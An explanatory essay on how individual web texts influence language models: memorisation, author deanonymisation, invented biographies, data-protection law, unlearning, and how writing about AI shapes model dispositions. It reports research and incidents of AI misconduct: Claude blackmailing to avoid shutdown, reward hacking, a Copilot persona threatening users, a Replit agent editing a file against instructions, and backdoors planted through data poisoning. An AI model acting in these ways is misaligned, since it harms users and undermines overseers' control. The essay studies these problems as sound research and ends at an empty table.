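The pseudonym adds another obstacle. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same factual questions under different names for the same person or thing. Pythia-12B, an older open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. It also got a footballer's sport right under the name Pepillo II but wrong under his legal name, José García Castro. The models handled spelling changes well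 but aliases much less well. Accuracy depended partly on how common the name was and partly on how often the person appeared under any name, so models do connect aliases to some extent. But if no page links the forum user's alias to a legal name, training gives a model little basis for connecting the two.

A model asked by name about the author of a single post has almost no information to use. If it retained anything from the post, it was probably the slight increase in the probability of the wording that Banaei and colleagues measured, and a question containing only a name is unlikely to reveal that. If the author shares a name with someone better known, such as a footballer, the model will probably describe that person instead.

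### Recognizing a writer from an unseen text

Models can also infer who wrote a text, even one that is new to them, by matching its style and content to what they have learned about the writer from other pages.

Gwern, in *You Should Write More Online*, reports that models can identify his anonymous comments and imitate his style. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper described a similar experience with Claude Opus 4.7. Her *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* reports that it recognized her unpublished drafts, her school-age writing and her work in genres in which she had never published. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* quotes a test in which it named her from 125 words of a draft column, while ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other well-known writers. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) reports that a friend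 got the same result on another computer, so the model is unlikely to have taken her name from her account. Piper noted that much of her writing is online and that a political column narrows the range of likely authors.

Other writers had similar results. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) recounts that Claude needed 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel to identify the columnist Megan McArdle. A blogger who counts himself among the most minor internet personalities reports in *Claude knows who you are* that Claude recognized him too. But Claude could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names, according to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026). Results also vary between versions. A commenter on *Claude doesn't know who you are* found that Opus 4.8 first refused to guess and then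 failed on a text that Opus 4.7 attributed correctly.

People tend to share striking successes, so such stories can't establish how often models get it right. Desai and colleagues had a much better test. One member of the team had co-chaired the programme committee of ICML 2020, a machine learning conference, and had access to 15,136 reviews by 3,342 reviewers that nobody had ever published. The models got the text of a review, with no web search and no list of candidates. 一水 (2026), in *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, gives the results:

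| Developer | Model | Reviews attributed to the right person |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 55.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.8% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 37.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% |

Fable 5.2 did about as well (56%) on 398 private reviews from other conferences. Reviewers at such conferences are mostly researchers with papers online, so these rates don't apply to the general public.

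A model might name a reviewer just by knowing who works on the subject. To test how much that explains, Desai and colleagues used 34 papers that appeared after Opus 5.5's training data ended and that a detector classified as human-written. Opus 5.5 named one of the authors for 12% of the papers when given topic keywords, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text. Topic alone therefore explains little of the success, though a full paper contains clues other than style. Reviewers who cited their own work were easy to identify, but few did, and models also named some who didn't.

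A model might be able to recognize the forum user in this way. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in a year. Accuracy depended on how much of a person's writing was in the training data, so it would probably be lower for someone with a total of 200 comments, and lower still for someone who had posted only once.

A model that names the writer of a review it has never seen has retained something about that writer's habits. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that an individual author can leave a lasting mark on a model, but the mark probably comes from many texts together, and removing any one of them might make no difference.

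A model with web access needs much less information in its weights to identify an author. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents descriptions of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, edited to remove links to their real identities. The agents identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names they offered were right. These users had all linked their accounts to their real identities, so they were easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. The researchers couldn't rule out that the models had memorized some of the forum, but more reasoning improved the results in related tests, which memory alone wouldn't explain. A pseudonymous author may therefore be identifiable even if the model remembers nothing about them.

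### Invented lives

A model that lacks information about a person still assigns a probability to every next word, and some biography will always be more probable than the others. "Actor" was a reasonable guess for Jack Back. Pythia-12B also called the baseball player Stan Coveleski an actor when given a common misspelling of his name.

The model may not detect that it is guessing. Ye and colleagues asked the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 whether its own answers were correct. It judged about 84% of them correctly when the questions came from academic texts in its training data, but only about 54% when they concerned later events, where chance would give 50%. For later events, the team kept only questions that the models had failed in an earlier test, which may exaggerate the difference.

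Two complaints by noyb, a privacy organization in Vienna, concerned such guesses. One, filed with the Austrian data protection authority in April 2024, was on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. OpenAI said it could block answers that mentioned the person, but could not correct the date or block only the date.

In March 2025, noyb filed a far more serious complaint in Norway. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. He had never been accused of any crime, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The invented prison term was also realistic, because 21 years is Norway's maximum for most crimes.

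By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT searched the web when users asked about people and no longer produced this story. Noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model. But the model may never have stored it, since a model can generate such a story from a few real facts and the usual content of crime reports. In that case, there would be no false record to delete, and the same model could later generate a story about a different crime.

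### Whether a model holds personal data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. People can ask an organization to correct such data and, under some conditions, to erase it. A training corpus full of signed blog posts contains personal data, and so does a chatbot's answer about Holmen, but regulators have disagreed about whether a model's weights do.

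Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model stores no personal data. The paper reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and turns them into mathematical relationships, so the weights contain no information about an identifiable person. On this view, people could still exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but they could not demand changes to the model itself. Unlawful training also would not automatically make it unlawful to use the finished model.

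The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different position in Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order remedies up to and including its deletion.

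The Board's approach fits the evidence better. If a model gives a blogger's employer and opinions with search switched off, it contains that information in some form. Hamburg is right that nobody can point to the weights that hold it, but the Board's test depends on what people can extract from a model. A large general model would probably not count as anonymous under that test, because extractable information about a few thousand well-known people is enough to fail it. This would do little for the author of a single post, since the model probably holds nothing about them that anyone could extract.

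Later court decisions have dealt with parts of the problem. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts, but that case was only about training. In September 2025, in a case involving the Single Resolution Board, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the same coded data can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether the holder can reasonably identify the people concerned. The Court also held that opinions relate to the person who expresses them, because they reflect that person's thinking. An unsigned post full of opinions could therefore become personal data for anyone with a practical way of identifying its author, and models are making authors easier to identify. In November 2025 the Munich court ruled for GEMA. That case concerned copyright, but the court rejected an argument much like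 Hamburg's.

### Removing a person from a model

The only sure method is to delete the person's data from the corpus and retrain the model from scratch. A single post is easy to delete, but retraining is far too expensive for so small a trace. The blogger's data is hard even to delete, because removing all 3,000 posts would leave the reviews, replies and quotations in which other people describe the blogger's views. When Kandpal and colleagues removed every document relevant to their few hundred trivia questions, they lost about 30% of the corpus.

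Developers would much rather adjust the finished model, a process researchers call unlearning. One method runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, changing the weights to make that text less probable. Another trains the model to reply that it doesn't know. Either can damage related knowledge, so developers usually also train the model on material it should keep.

In *TOFU* (2024), Maini, Feng and colleagues tested such methods on fictional authors. They trained models on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors, then tried to make the models forget some authors and remember the rest. They compared the results with models that had never been trained on the authors to be forgotten. None of the standard methods they tried came close to matching those models without damaging the model in other ways. Yet this was an easy case, because all the information about each author came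 from a small, known set of texts.

Unlearning methods that seem to work may only hide the information. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhiwei Zhang et al., 2024) reports that after unlearning meant to preserve their other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. When the researchers stored the weights at lower precision, a routine way to make models cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding them undid much of the change.

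The different names that Nishida and colleagues studied suggest another risk. A model that no longer answers questions about a blogger's legal name might still answer them about a pseudonym, or recognize the blogger's style in an unsigned text. Anyone checking whether unlearning has worked would need to test the legal name, pseudonyms and style, preferably comparing the results with those of a model that never trained on the person.

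Companies can block a name in a chatbot's output, which works immediately but leaves the model's weights unchanged. The block can also stop the chatbot from discussing everyone else with that name. Companies can also leave the person's pages out of the next training corpus, but this removes nothing from models already in use. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep running the old weights indefinitely.

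## How a mass of text shapes a model's dispositions

People who write about how AI assistants should behave hope that future assistants will, for example, admit when they have guessed, whoever is asking. That would be a change in a model's dispositions, its tendencies to respond in certain ways across many situations. The writers seldom need the model to know who they are. Researchers measure a disposition as a rate, such as the share of several thousand test questions on which a model picks the deceptive option. Millions of documents together could shift that rate even if nobody could extract any of them from the model.

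### The role of the assistant

A base model, one that has only been through pretraining, has no default personality. As Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains, it learns to imitate whoever wrote the text it is continuing, and so learns to play many roles. Post-training then teaches it to play one of them all the time, usually a friendly, mild-mannered assistant.

A model can still play the other roles. In February 2024 a Reddit user told Microsoft's Copilot that they disliked its new name, SupremacyAGI, and resented being legally required to worship it. Both the name and the law were made up, but Copilot adopted the role. It insisted on being called SupremacyAGI, claimed to be the user's superior and master, and threatened one user with torture and death. Microsoft fixed the problem within days.

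A base model can only learn how an AI assistant behaves from text about AI, which includes news reports, film plots, safety research and posts like our author's. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) calls what the model learns its alignment prior, meaning the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours it draws from when prompted to act as a particular persona. Aligned behaviour is roughly what the developers intended, and misaligned behaviour includes deceiving them or resisting shutdown.

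A simple way to picture the prior is that the model is unsure which character the words "AI assistant" refer to:

P(deceives | AI assistant) = sum over characters of P(character | AI assistant) × P(deceives | character)

Suppose a base model has a 70% chance of playing an honest helper who deceives people 5% of the time, and a 30% chance of playing a scheming machine from a film that does so 80% of the time. The model will then deceive people in 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 80% = 27.5% of cases. If more text about honest assistants reduces the chance of playing the scheming machine to 10%, the rate falls to 12.5%, even though each character deceives people as often as before.

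Most writing about AI describes it from the outside, but training on these descriptions can still change how a model acts, through what researchers call out-of-context learning. The model learns statements during training and later applies them in a different setting, where nothing in its context repeats them. If most of the statements describe AIs that lie and seize power, a model in the role of an AI may do the same because its training text led it to predict that behavior. Tice and colleagues, following a 2025 essay by the researcher Alex Turner, call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

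### Descriptions of cheating

Early in 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested out-of-context learning at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task as intended, for instance by altering the tests that check a piece of code. The team trained models on machine-written documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but never demonstrated the behavior.

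*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* describes an experiment that trained models on two different sets of documents. The essay is by AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems escape human control. One set, in the style of encyclopedia articles and blog posts, described Claude as a habitual reward hacker. The other described it as a model that never cheats. On difficult tasks where cheating was tempting, the model trained on the first set cheated more.

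Hu and colleagues call their results preliminary, but the experiment shows that descriptions alone can change a model's behaviour. It is less informative about ordinary web text, because the documents named the model being tested, all made the same claim, and were given to the model in a separate, concentrated stage after pretraining. Even simple post-training that addressed the model's behaviour then removed most of the effect.

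### Pretraining with and without text about AI

Tice and colleagues trained models from scratch to test whether mixing text about AI into pretraining affects them. They trained each 6.9-billion-weight model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The four main versions differed in the text about AI in their training data.

The baseline used the web text unfiltered. For the filtered version, the team removed documents with terms such as "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", and documents that combined a word like "robot" with a negative one like "kills". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the team replaced by repeating documents from the remainder. The other two versions kept all the web text and added about 1% synthetic documents, which other models wrote as news articles, research papers, stories and lecture transcripts. The AIs in these documents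 made misaligned choices in one version and aligned choices in the other.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model is asked to design its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. For the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and podcasts, the team had generated an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind per question, describing AIs in similar situations. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so the team could use them to check whether an effect spread beyond the scenarios in the added text.

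The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. It includes two further versions, which the team made by training the finished baseline on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic.

| Training text | Article questions | Held-out questions | Article questions after post-training | Held-out questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
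| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misalignment text throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Misalignment text only at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
| Alignment text throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Alignment text only at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

The clearest result before post-training is the drop from 45% to 9% with alignment text. The drop also appeared on the held-out questions, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. Filtering helped less, and Tice and colleagues suggest this is because the filtered model had hardly encountered AIs in high-stakes situations, while many of the alignment documents described an AI that considered the harmful option and rejected it for stated reasons.

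The evidence that bad examples make a model worse is weaker. Misalignment text throughout training raised the rate on article questions from 45% to 51% and had no effect on the held-out ones. Choosing at random between two options would give 50%, so neither figure indicates much of a preference. The baseline was also the model most inclined to pick an option because of its position in the list. The team averaged over both orders, which pulls such a model's score toward 50% and may explain part of its gap with the filtered model.

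A good score on this test might also reflect a fairly narrow change, because the documents and the questions concerned the same kinds of dilemma, even where no document matched a question. The versions of the model barely differed on a standard personality questionnaire covering traits such as agreeableness and openness.

The content of the text mattered a great deal. The team tried two collections of stories instead of synthetic documents. One consisted of old novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. The stories reduced misaligned choices much less than the synthetic documents did. Most of the stories' text was plot and scenery, and the AI was often a minor character in situations with little at stake.

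### What post-training left

All the models then went through the same post-training, based on the published recipe for Olmo 3. They trained on about 2.15 million example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers. The model with alignment text throughout still did far better than the baseline, at 13% against 35%, though the difference had shrunk from 36 points to 22.

The effect of misalignment text depended on when the model trained on it. The model that trained on such text throughout ended up better than the baseline, at 27%. Tice and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that a model pretrained on many bad examples has a clearer internal representation of bad behaviour, which post-training can suppress more easily. But the model that trained on misalignment text only at the end, and on about a tenth as much of it, stayed worse than the baseline, at 46%, and the harm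 extended to the held-out questions. Recency seems to matter for dispositions much as it did for the traces of single documents that Banaei and colleagues measured.

The fairest test of ordinary web writing compares the baseline with the filtered model, because the filter removed text that people had published. Neither collection of synthetic documents resembles what a blogger contributes. Before post-training, filtering lowered the rate on article questions by 14 points. Afterwards the difference was only 4 points, or 10 if the prompt began by telling the model that it was an AI assistant. The existing discussion of AI on the web therefore appeared to make these models somewhat worse, but post-training removed a good part of the effect.

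The team also tested two ordinary models of similar size from Ai2. OLMo 2 7B chose the misaligned action on 17% of the article questions and Olmo 3 7B on 15%, close to the 13% for the best post-trained model with alignment text throughout. The Ai2 models had much more training of other kinds, so the comparison can't isolate a cause, but it suggests that developers can get similar scores without adding documents about well-behaved AIs.

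Two more experiments tested whether further training would change these dispositions. Training on about 730 million tokens of harmless programming tasks and quiz questions left the rates roughly unchanged. But training on subtly harmful medical, financial or sports advice made all four main models broadly misaligned, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The model trained with alignment text was no more resistant than the others.

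Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and the team could not afford to repeat the runs with different random starts. Small differences in the table could therefore be chance variation between runs. The models were also too weak for tests of long tasks with tools, so all the figures come from choices between two written options.

### A repeat at OpenAI

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, repeated part of the experiment with a stronger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. The researchers made three versions. One trained on 230,000 of the alignment documents from Tice and colleagues (about 340 million tokens), another trained on the same number of misalignment documents, and the third skipped this stage. All three then had post-training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training, which could have hidden the effect.

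On the original multiple-choice questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order. The differences between them were smaller than in the first study, and all three chose the aligned action far more often. The differences were even smaller on the held-out questions.

The pattern did not hold on tests that looked less like the documents. In seven chat-based tests, the alignment and misalignment versions mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version with no extra documents. The alignment version did better in a blackmail scenario, but the misalignment version did better on a test of concern for human well-being. In tests where the model used tools to complete tasks, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

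OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document could help because any text about alignment, however the AIs in it behave, may make the subject more salient to a model, so that it learns good behaviour faster in later training. That would also fit the first study, where a model with misalignment text throughout its training behaved better than the baseline. If so, an essay warning that AIs may deceive their users need not make a model more deceptive, and might even help. OpenAI also raises the less welcome possibility that the documents made the models better at recognizing alignment tests, and that the models behaved well because they were being tested.

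The repeat used one recipe and a fairly small amount of text, and the researchers are still interested in other versions of the method. But it is the closest thing to an independent replication, and it confirms the effect only near the training documents.

### Anthropic's account of the blackmail

Anthropic has made stronger claims for the method. In a 2025 experiment, its researchers gave Claude Opus 4 control of the email system at an invented company. The emails revealed that an executive was about to take the model offline and was having an affair. The model used blackmail in up to 96% of scenarios that threatened its goals or existence, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*.

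In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes. Post-training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, or the behaviour might have carried over from training on unrelated tasks. The third possibility was a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and hardly ever had the model act on its own with tools. They think this gap was the main cause. They hypothesise that when a model is in a situation its safety training doesn't cover, it reverts to the expectations it learned in pretraining, treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continuing it as such stories usually go.

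In a scenario that tempts the model to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had associated good behaviour with a character called Claude, and that under another name the model reverted to a more general notion of an AI. But the model still misbehaved fairly often when it was called Claude, so the name can't be the whole explanation.

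The researchers then tried to change the expectations directly through synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on machine-written documents that resemble ordinary web text. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behaved well and gave it some generic chat training. The stories did not target blackmail or the other situations in the tests. The model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without the stories.

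A larger collection added documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. With a large, carefully built mixture of such documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In other runs, the team added about 12,000 stories whose characters set boundaries, coped with criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations, which reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

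The success of these stories seems to conflict with the poor results Tice and colleagues got from fiction. The models, tests and stories all differed, so no single cause is certain. Anthropic's stories narrated the AI's thoughts and reasons at length, whereas Huck's companion was a supporting character in a plot about something else. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know whether the psychological content was essential or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

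The team also checked whether the effect survived reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good answers. They took four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on the constitutional documents, and rewarded all four for harmless behaviour. The versions trained on the documents started out better and remained so throughout. This is good evidence that the effect persists, but the test was a favourable one, because the rewards encouraged much the same conduct as the documents. OpenAI rewarded correct answers in mathematics and coding, which did not particularly encourage the behaviour the documents had taught.

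### What Anthropic tested and what it inferred

When Anthropic announced these findings on social media, it said it believed the original source of the blackmail was internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. The Indian Express reported that the company had traced the behaviour to such text, which is more than the experiments established.

The experiments showed that adding documents about good AIs reduced the blackmail, that the AI's name affected a similar behaviour, and that reinforcement learning did not make matters worse. Kutasov and colleagues inferred from these results that the model was drawing on its pretraining. They further inferred that it had "most likely" learned to expect such behaviour from science fiction. To test this second inference, they would have had to train a Claude model without those stories and see whether it still blackmailed anyone.

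Good stories might reduce blackmail even if the model had picked up the idea from crime novels, from news about human blackmailers, or by working out that a threat would keep it running, so their success doesn't show what caused the behavior. The closest to a direct test is Tice and colleagues' filtered model, which gives Anthropic's view some support. But that model was much smaller and answered multiple-choice questions, and the filter removed technical articles and news along with the fiction.

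### The case that post-training dominates

In an essay from the time of Claude 4, before any of the 2026 experiments, AI Futures Project argued that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values. The group has a stake in the question because critics had told it that publishing stories about dangerous AI might help create such an AI.

The group's main evidence was how chatbots behaved. Claude mostly acted like the helpful and honest assistant its developer had trained, not like the Terminator. It also seemed to share its developer's interest in altruism and animal rights, which most people who write online care less about. When it did misbehave, for instance by flattering users, the cause was more often rewards in post-training than anything in web text.

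The group expected reinforcement learning on hard problems, such as programming tasks, to create drives of its own, because a model rewarded only for success may come to treat other instructions as obstacles. Its example was an AI agent from the software company Replit that kept trying to edit a file after users had told it not to. The group also expected reasoning training to grow from between 1% and 10% of the computing used in training to about half by 2026. It admitted that it knew of no formal argument linking a stage's share of computing to how much that stage shapes a model's values.

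Later work supports much of this. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and report improvements on dozens of tests, including in fields the training did not cover. Anthropic's own results also point to the strength of post-training. Three million tokens of chats in which the model gave users thoughtful advice about ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour in the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests from 22% to about 1%. The documents had reduced blackmail only to 19%, though from a higher starting point in a different model. And Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

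A commenter on the group's essay raised what is still the best objection. They suggested that an AI may fall back on characters it learned earlier when a situation is far enough from anything in post-training. Anthropic later adopted essentially the same idea, called the reversion hypothesis. It could be true even if post-training is powerful, as long as the effects of post-training don't reach every situation.

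### When two motives fit the same examples

Researchers can test this dispute by giving a model post-training that is consistent with more than one motive. Chloe Li and colleagues (2026) did this with a method they call Model Spec Midtraining. They first trained models on text about a model spec, the document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave, and then on example conversations. The conversations left open how the models should behave in other situations, and the earlier text influenced how the models generalized from them. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) then examined how well such results hold up, using models with up to 110 billion weights.

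In the main experiment, a model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. One group of models first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter for distributing work fairly, regardless of cost. Another group first trained on documents about dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crew. Both groups then trained on the same 8,192 example decisions, in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice, so a model could not infer from the examples which principle to follow.

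The researchers then tested the largest models, which had received 190 million tokens of this midtraining, on cases where the two principles conflicted. Models from the first group followed the charter 90% of the time, and those from the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Their post-training was identical, so the difference must have come from the documents. This is hard to square with a strong version of the claim that post-training dominates.

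A small change to the examples reversed the result. When the team replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew at the charter's expense, the first group followed the charter only 13% of the time. The opposite change reduced the second group's preference for the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%. In the first case, fewer than 100,000 tokens of examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents.

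When asked about the charter in a chat, the reversed models described its rules correctly and stated a preference for them over profit, both about as often as before. So a model can describe and endorse a principle it absorbed from documents while acting on a different one. An author who gets a chatbot to agree that assistants should admit to guessing has learned little about whether the chatbot does so.

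Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents could teach two of the charter's seven clauses that the examples never demonstrated. Documents about the charter raised the largest model's compliance with these clauses from 19% to 53%, and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. The gain shrank when general descriptions replaced the documents that showed a dispatcher applying the two clauses. Concrete accounts of what an AI did therefore seem to teach more than statements of principle, at least in this setting.

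The effect also depended on the type of post-training. In another model, the documents raised adherence to the charter by 34 points when post-training used example decisions, but by only 8 points when it used reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task without letting the model reason first. A version that did reason before answering often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew.

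These results come from an artificial task, mostly with a single run for each condition, and the researchers expect that the leading companies have better methods than the public ones. Other work they review had similar results. Cho and colleagues (2026) found that documents about a constitution helped in several settings but less when a model had to resist pressure, and O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found that the effects depended on details of the training. Mayne and colleagues (2026) found that models can fail to learn negations from documents, so a page saying that an AI would never blackmail anyone might not teach what its author intended.

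### Where the earlier text still matters

AI Futures Project is right that post-training usually wins when it conflicts with pretraining. The charter experiment shows this most clearly, and OpenAI's repeat suggests that heavy training on reasoning can erase the effect of documents even when the two don't conflict. But the group's conclusion that pretraining hardly matters doesn't follow, because post-training can't cover every situation and its examples usually fit more than one motive. In the experiments where post-training didn't settle how the model should act, earlier text sometimes determined what it did.

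Such gaps occur in practice. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic of models that had become broadly misaligned under realistic training conditions. Ordinary alignment training made the models behave safely in chats, but they still misbehaved on tasks with tools. Documents that broke the association between reward hacking and being a bad AI removed the wider misalignment. Claude's blackmail also appeared in a kind of task that its safety training had neglected.

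Developers can narrow these gaps once they find them. Anthropic has done so since Claude Opus 4.5 with a mixture of documents, example conversations and more varied rewards. Developers can also filter text out of the training data or add their own, as AI Futures Project points out. It also claims that any one story is a tiny part of that data. If stories about bad AIs ever proved harmful, it would be easier for a few companies to change their training data than for everyone else to stop writing about the risk.

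## How much text it takes to move a model

Tice and colleagues added 5.5 billion tokens of documents about well-behaved AIs to their training data, as much text as about four million blog posts of 1,000 words. These documents made up 1% of the data and cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. How much a single post could do depends on why the documents had this effect. A post loses influence as corpora grow if influence depends on a text's share of the corpus, but corpus size hardly matters if some fixed number of documents is enough. The stage of training at which a model gets the text might matter more than either its share of the corpus or the number of documents.

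### One post's share

The simplest assumption is that every token contributed equally to the drop of 36 percentage points. Our 1,300-token post would then contribute

36 points ÷ 5.5 billion tokens × 1,300 tokens ≈ 0.0000085 points

In a corpus of about 550 billion tokens, the post would change about one answer in 12 million. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, its share would be about 27 times smaller, and its effect would fall to 0.0000003 percentage points, or one answer in 320 million. No test could detect either effect, because the wording and layout of the prompts alone gave the baseline model's rate a standard error of about 2 points, more than 200,000 times the larger estimate.

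The calculation assumes that a developer trains on the post exactly once, and it makes several other assumptions that could put it well off.

Later documents probably have less effect than earlier ones. The rate can't fall below zero, and when Tice and colleagues checked their models during midtraining, most had reached roughly their final rates early on. The researchers take this as some evidence that much less text could have had the same effect. If earlier documents do have more effect, averaging over all 5.5 billion tokens underestimates the effect of one extra post.

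The added documents were also unusually well suited to the test because the team wrote them about the same types of dilemma as the test questions. The estimate is therefore too high for an ordinary post. The old novels with a kind AI added had far less effect, although they totaled 881 million tokens, compared with 500 million tokens of synthetic documents in a midtraining run.

Kutasov and colleagues found an even larger difference between kinds of text in post-training. Three million tokens of advice to users about ethical dilemmas worked as well as about 85 million tokens of chats modelled on the tests. When the team skipped the last step in writing that advice, in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Both versions of the advice had a similar number of tokens, so volume alone would not have predicted the difference.

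The estimate could be too high or too low if a behaviour appears only after a model has trained on a threshold amount of text about it. Most posts would then change nothing, but the one that reached the threshold would change a lot.

The estimate is too high because post-training weakens the effect. The post's effect in the smaller corpus falls to about 0.000005 points if we use the 22-point gap that remained after post-training. Leading developers do much more post-training than Tice and colleagues did, and OpenAI's repeat suggests that this may weaken the effect further.

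The last assumption is that a post's effect shrinks proportionally as the corpus grows. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed amount of text could be enough to change the behaviour of larger models, and there is good evidence that it is for one kind of behaviour.

### A fixed number of documents

In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in a model's training data to give it a hidden behaviour. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the corpus, which would be impractical for the largest models. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The planted documents taught the models to write nonsense whenever a particular rare phrase appeared.

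Models of every size tested learned the behaviour from 250 planted documents, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. With 100 documents, the models did not learn the behaviour. If the effect were proportional to the number of documents, 100 would have produced 40% of the effect of 250, so this looks more like a threshold.

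The number of planted documents also mattered more than their share of the training data when the team taught a model to switch from English to German after a rare phrase. The same was true when they planted examples in post-training data. In one of those experiments, raising the amount of ordinary data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

The planted documents in these experiments changed one narrow response, and the models wrote normally when the phrase was absent. An author who wants assistants to be more honest wants the change to appear in ordinary conversations, and the experiments don't show that 250 bloggers could achieve that.

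A simple calculation shows why the two cases differ. Suppose k pages give one answer to a question, and m other pages give different answers. The share of the relevant text that supports the first answer is

k ÷ (k + m)

This formula doesn't include the size of the whole corpus, so a larger corpus reduces the share only if it contains more pages that disagree. No ordinary page contains the rare phrase, so m is zero and the planted documents are all of the relevant text, however large the corpus is. For a question such as how an AI assistant behaves, m is in the millions and grows with the web.

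The experiment by Tice and colleagues is also consistent with this. Their filter for pages about AI flagged about 50 billion tokens of ordinary web text, so the 5.5 billion tokens they added were 1% of the corpus but about 10% of the text that mentioned AI. The filter also caught pages that mention AI only in passing, so the added documents probably made up an even larger share of the text about how AIs behave in a crisis.

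However, a large share of the relevant text is not enough. The 100 planted documents that failed were also the only text containing their phrase. A model apparently needs a certain number of examples to learn a pattern at all, and after that, competing text determines how far the pattern prevails. Souly and colleagues tested only simple patterns and don't know whether more complex behaviour would take more documents.

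They also found that further training on ordinary text slowly weakened the switch to German. They didn't test whether the planted behaviours would survive realistic post-training. A model may therefore pick up a narrow habit from a few documents but need more to retain it.

### Text near the end of training

Tice and colleagues also tried adding their documents only in midtraining. The table compares this with adding them throughout or only in the final stage after midtraining. It gives the percentage-point change from the baseline in misaligned choices on the article questions. The fourth column divides the change before post-training equally among all the added tokens, as in the calculation for our post.

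| Added text | Tokens | Change before post-training | Effect per 1,300 tokens (millionths of a point) | Change after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
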